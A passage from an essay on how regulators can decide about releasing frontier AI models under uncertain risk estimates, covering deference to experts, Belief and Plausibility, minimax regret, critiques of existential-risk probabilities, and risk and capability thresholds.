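A minister may not have the time or the knowledge for any of this, and may prefer to leave the decision to an expert. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, worked out when that is reasonable. In their account, you defer to an expert if, whatever decision you face, you expect to do at least as well by acting on her probabilities as by acting on your own. They call this condition Value and prove that it is equivalent to another, Total Trust:

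E(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t

Here X is any quantity, t is any number, and E is your own estimate. If you learn that the expert's estimate is at least 20%, yours must then be at least 20% too, and if you learn that hers is at most 1%, yours must be at most 1%. Dorst and colleagues also prove, for one quantity at a time, that you trust an expert in this sense exactly when you expect her estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) extends this result to measures that score all of an expert's estimates together.

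Estimators who play down danger fail the downward half of the test. Suppose an evaluator puts half of all models at a 1% risk and the other half at 20%. The minister thinks she is right about the 20% models, but that the ones she puts at 1% really average 5%. If he accepts risks of up to 3%, he should refuse every model rather than let her decide, because she would approve the models he puts at 5%. He should let her decide if he accepts risks of up to 10%, since she would then approve those models and refuse the 20% ones, as he would want. She is good at telling models apart, but Value requires her to be the better guide in every such decision, so the minister does not fully defer to her.

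Older theories of deference required you to adopt the expert's probability exactly. That leads to a contradiction if the expert is "modest", meaning she isn't sure her own opinions are the ones to follow. Total Trust allows for modesty, which matters here because an honest assessor of AI risk would admit to some of this doubt.

The theorem has two limits that matter for AI. First, it concerns experts whom you would trust on every subject, whereas an AI researcher may know a great deal about training models and little about pandemics. Dorst and colleagues conjecture that the equivalence also holds for a single question, but they proved only that anyone who would hand over all decisions on that question must also trust the expert on it. Second, the theorem assumes that decisions are made using the expert's probabilities and your values. A company's chief executive might have the best information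 and still not qualify, because he would weigh the company's profits differently than you would and might not report what he believes.

Even when an expert is trustworthy, it is better to hear her estimate and then decide for yourself, if you can. The blog post *local trust* gives the example of a weather forecaster, Alice. Before hearing her forecast, you think the chance of rain is 40%, and you would rather let her choose your bets than choose them using your own estimate. But you also know that when she says 75%, the chance is really 70%, so you would do even better by adjusting her figure and placing the bet yourself. Handing over the decision makes most sense when the expert can't share her evidence, or when there are too many decisions for you to consider each one.

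### Belief and Plausibility

Some risk analysts think experts should not be asked for a single probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) gives the example of a six-sided die of which we have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. A reasonable probability of rolling a star is 1/3, because one of the three sides we have seen has a star. But we know of only one star among all six sides, so the evidence for a star amounts to 1/6, which Lohn calls its Belief. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so its Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures our ignorance, and it would disappear if we saw the other three sides.

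An expert on AI would divide 100% among certainty that there will be a catastrophe, certainty that there won't be one, and ignorance. An expert who answers 25%, 75% and 0% has a Belief and a Plausibility of 25%. Another who answers 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6% has a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. Both would report a probability of 25% if they only compared the evidence on each side, as Lohn does. A legislator would want to know which expert she was hearing from, because more research could completely change the second expert's mind but could hardly change the first's.

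This may also explain some disagreements. In one study that Lohn discusses, a group worried about AI put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 25%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. He shows that both groups could have the same Belief, 0.05%. They would then agree about the evidence for extinction and disagree only about how strong the evidence against it is. Nobody asked the groups for their Beliefs, so we don't know whether they were the same.

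Lohn acknowledges the method's weaknesses. Different rules for combining experts' judgments can give very different results. His example uses two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe.

| What the experts think about the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule for combining them | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know | Either rule | 32% | 100% |
| They are certain there will be no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
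| They are certain there will be no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

The experts contradict each other in 29% of the combinations. Dempster's rule drops those combinations and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts them as ignorance. Lohn says no rule is always best and some cases produce paradoxes. He also acknowledges that experts would still be trying "to quantify the unknowable", and that they might do it less accurately than with probabilities, which they have had more practice using.

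Belief and Plausibility also aren't enough to settle a decision. If a regulator would accept a 5% risk, and an expert gives her a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%, she still has to decide how to treat the ignorance. Ignoring it, as Lohn does, gives a 25% probability of catastrophe. Splitting it evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe gives 50%. The evidence doesn't favor either choice.

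Lohn's practical advice doesn't depend on the mathematics. He suggests that policymakers keep asking for the probability of a catastrophe, but also ask how strong the evidence is for one and how strong it is against one. Someone who puts the risk at "more than 10%" could answer both questions in a few minutes.

### Pause or release

Suppose a company wants to release a model, and the regulator could make it pause for six months to fix its safeguards. The pause would cost society $20 billion in lost benefits and, to keep the example simple, would remove the risk completely. A catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. As before, the risk if the company releases the model now is either 0.1% or 5%.

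Under the expected-value rule, which picks the action with the smallest expected loss, the regulator should pause if the risk is above 2%, since 2% of $1 trillion is $20 billion.

If she doesn't trust any probability for the two risk levels, she can use minimax regret instead. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defines the regret of an action as the gap between its result and the best result available in the same circumstances:

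regret(c, s) = max over actions d of w(d, s) − w(c, s)

Here w(c, s) is how well things turn out if she takes action c and the true state of the world is s. She finds the largest regret each action could cause and picks the action whose largest regret is smallest.

| | Release | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the risk is 0.1% | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| Loss if the risk is 5% | $50 billion | $20 billion |
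| Expected loss with no report | $25.5 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected loss after the company says "low" | $23.4 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected loss after the evaluator says "low" | $9.9 billion | $20 billion |
| Largest regret | $30 billion | $19 billion |

Without a report, she pauses under both rules. If the evaluator reassures her, she releases the model under the expected-value rule but still pauses under minimax regret, where the report has no effect because it has not ruled out the 5%. Minimax regret therefore protects her from a misleading report but also prevents her from using a good one.

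Minimax regret is less cautious than preparing for the worst case, as *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) notes in a review of climate economics. If the pause cost $30 billion, a regulator who looked only at the worst case would still pause, since releasing the model could lead to a loss of $50 billion. Under minimax regret she would release it, because her largest regret would be $20 billion if she released the model and $29 billion if she paused.

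The result depends on which possibilities she lists. Instead of two levels of risk, she could list two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe. Releasing the model could then cause a regret of $980 billion, and she would pause even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out a real proposal in similar terms, a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. It gives human extinction as the consequence of wrongly refusing to sign. The consequences of wrongly halting are lost economic, medical and military benefits, and falling behind countries that don't comply. If only those consequences were listed, minimax regret would favour signing however unlikely extinction was. If the regulator kept her two levels of risk but also thought that a foreign rival might overtake during the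 pause, raising the cost of pausing to $60 billion, she would release the model instead.

Climate researchers have applied the rule to a much longer list of possibilities. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) took 100 model structures from the published literature, worked out policies from them, and looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret. It averaged over uncertain quantities within each model but not over the models, much as the table above averages over outcomes but not over the two risk levels. The most robust policies cut emissions faster, but nobody can make the same comparison for AI catastrophe, which doesn't have 100 published models.

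The regulator may do better to look for an action that works well whether the risk is 0.1% or 5%. Suppose the company could release the model to a few monitored customers first, which would cost $5 billion and cut the risk by three-quarters. The expected loss would be about $5.3 billion at the lower risk and $17.5 billion at the higher. This is the best of the three options for any risk between 0.7% and 6%, so the regulator no longer needs to know whether the evaluator's 1% is more accurate than her own 2.55%. Even if the risk is only 0.1%, she will have wasted just over $4 billion. Robust Decision Making, an approach common in planning for climate change and disasters, tests options against many possible futures in this way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that its suitability for the most advanced AI remains largely untested.

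The decision depends on the $1 trillion as much as on the probabilities. If the disaster were human extinction and the regulator valued each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, she should pause at any risk above 1 in 4 million. The tournament's superforecasters and AI experts both gave estimates thousands of times higher than that. Their disagreement would therefore not affect her decision, but it would still matter if the pause removed only a tiny part of the risk or created new risks.

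Narayanan and Kapoor warn against this kind of calculation in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Some people also count everyone who might ever be born, which makes the loss so large that almost any probability justifies almost any sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs everything else. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the comparison doesn't fit AI, because the probabilities that people claim are "very far from tiny". People do claim such probabilities, but Narayanan and Kapoor dispute whether they are right.

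### Whether a government may coerce people on the strength of a guess

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is as much about democracy as about how the estimates are calculated. They accept that a company or a private investor may act on any forecast it likes. But a government that restricts people's freedom has to give them a reason, and Narayanan and Kapoor hold that it should not base such restrictions on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government banned the open release of AI models, so that people could no longer download and modify them, small companies and academics would lose most. Officials would have to tell them why, and citing a panel's median estimate of 3% would not explain the ban if the panel's members couldn't say where their numbers came from.

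Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people who rely on high estimates to argue for restrictions bear the burden of showing that those estimates aren't exaggerated. They see less need to examine whether forecasters underestimate the risk, because hardly anyone cites a low estimate as a reason to restrict anything. They recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and would be worth having even if the risk were negligible.

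One reader commented under the essay that the uncertainty applies to both sides. The essay concludes in part that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also an estimate that critics could call equally unreliable. The reader asked why policies should have to be helpful if the risk is negligible but not if it is high. The staged release above, for example, is the best option over a wide range of risks, but it fails Narayanan and Kapoor's test because it would waste money if the model were harmless.

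*Big Bang, Low Bar* makes the more basic point that doing nothing is one of the options. A government that lets a company release a model has decided that the risk is acceptable, which requires some view of the risk. It may have only rough and disputed probabilities to work with. People the model would harm can also ask for a justification, since they did not agree to the risk, just as the small company did not agree to the ban.

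Who has to prove what depends on the starting point a society chooses, and no estimate of the risk can settle that choice by itself. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, while a government that wants to ban a book has to show why. The case for treating a powerful AI model like a medicine is stronger if its release can't be undone, and weaker if the danger is speculative and the restriction severe, which favors treating it like a book.

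Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people deserve better reasons than a number from a stranger, but those reasons don't have to be probabilities. The UK AI Security Institute watched OpenAI's models break into its most difficult simulated network, and a government can explain to anyone why that is a reason for stricter security rules. Such an observation is a better basis for coercion than a median forecast or a risk report whose main evidence the public can't read. This suggests that, wherever possible, laws should refer to things evaluators can observe.

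### Thresholds that inform a decision without settling it

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a way to combine observable tests with estimates of risk. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do before its developer has to add safeguards. People care about risk, but capabilities are much easier to test.

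One recommendation is to start with a risk threshold, use a causal model to find the capabilities that would exceed it, and then rely mainly on tests for those capabilities. Suppose 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon that could kill a million people, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. A regulator decides that an AI model may add no more than 0.01 percentage points to the yearly risk. The model would reach that limit if it raised each group's chance by half, to 1.5 in 100,000, so the capability threshold would be that level of help. Evaluators could test for it by giving volunteers harmless tasks that need the same skills, with and without the model.

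The regulator would still have to choose the 0.01, and other industries offer no obvious figure to copy. Koessler and colleagues found that the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. Dutch nuclear regulators make their limit 100 times stricter whenever the number of deaths rises tenfold. For a catastrophe that killed 800 million people, the same formula would set the limit at less than 2 in 10²¹ per year, and no safety argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

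Other industries' limits on the risk to each individual are easier to apply to AI. Many regulators set the limit at a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. A model with a 0.1% yearly chance of killing a tenth of humanity would expose the average person to a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times that limit. Britain's nuclear regulator calls any risk to the public above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable. So even an estimate that AI researchers would consider optimistic is high by the standards of other industries. AI might bring larger benefits than those industries, and Koessler and colleagues think a threshold should take that into account. They would rather have regulators set the threshold than companies, since companies don't bear most of the harm.

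One argument for setting a limit on risk in advance is that a company that has already spent billions on a model will be tempted to judge whatever risk it poses acceptable, and a published limit makes that harder. Another is that a common unit, such as expected deaths, lets a government compare the risks from cyberattacks and pathogens and spend its safety budget where it does the most good.

But a strict limit would tempt the company to lower its estimate instead. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps, so that one estimates the chance that terrorists acquire a pathogen and another the chance that they manage to release it. Each assessor would then know less about how their answer affected the total. Regulators may also need to make their own estimates.

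Koessler and colleagues say that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, mainly because current estimates are so unreliable. If an estimate exceeded the threshold, the company might have to run further tests with outside evaluators, or notify its board or the regulator, who could have the power to stop the release. Whether an estimate fell just above or just below the threshold would not by itself decide whether the release went ahead. Koessler and colleagues would give thresholds more weight if estimates improved.

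Capability thresholds leave room for argument too. METR and Anthropic, for example, disagreed about the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A threshold is supposed to stop deciders from ignoring an estimate they don't like, but the more discretion they have, the easier it is to ignore. A regulator could limit this by requiring anyone who proceeds above the threshold to publish the estimate and their reasons for overriding it. The reasons might be good, such as a flaw in the estimate or an unusually large benefit, and outsiders could judge them without calculating the risk themselves.
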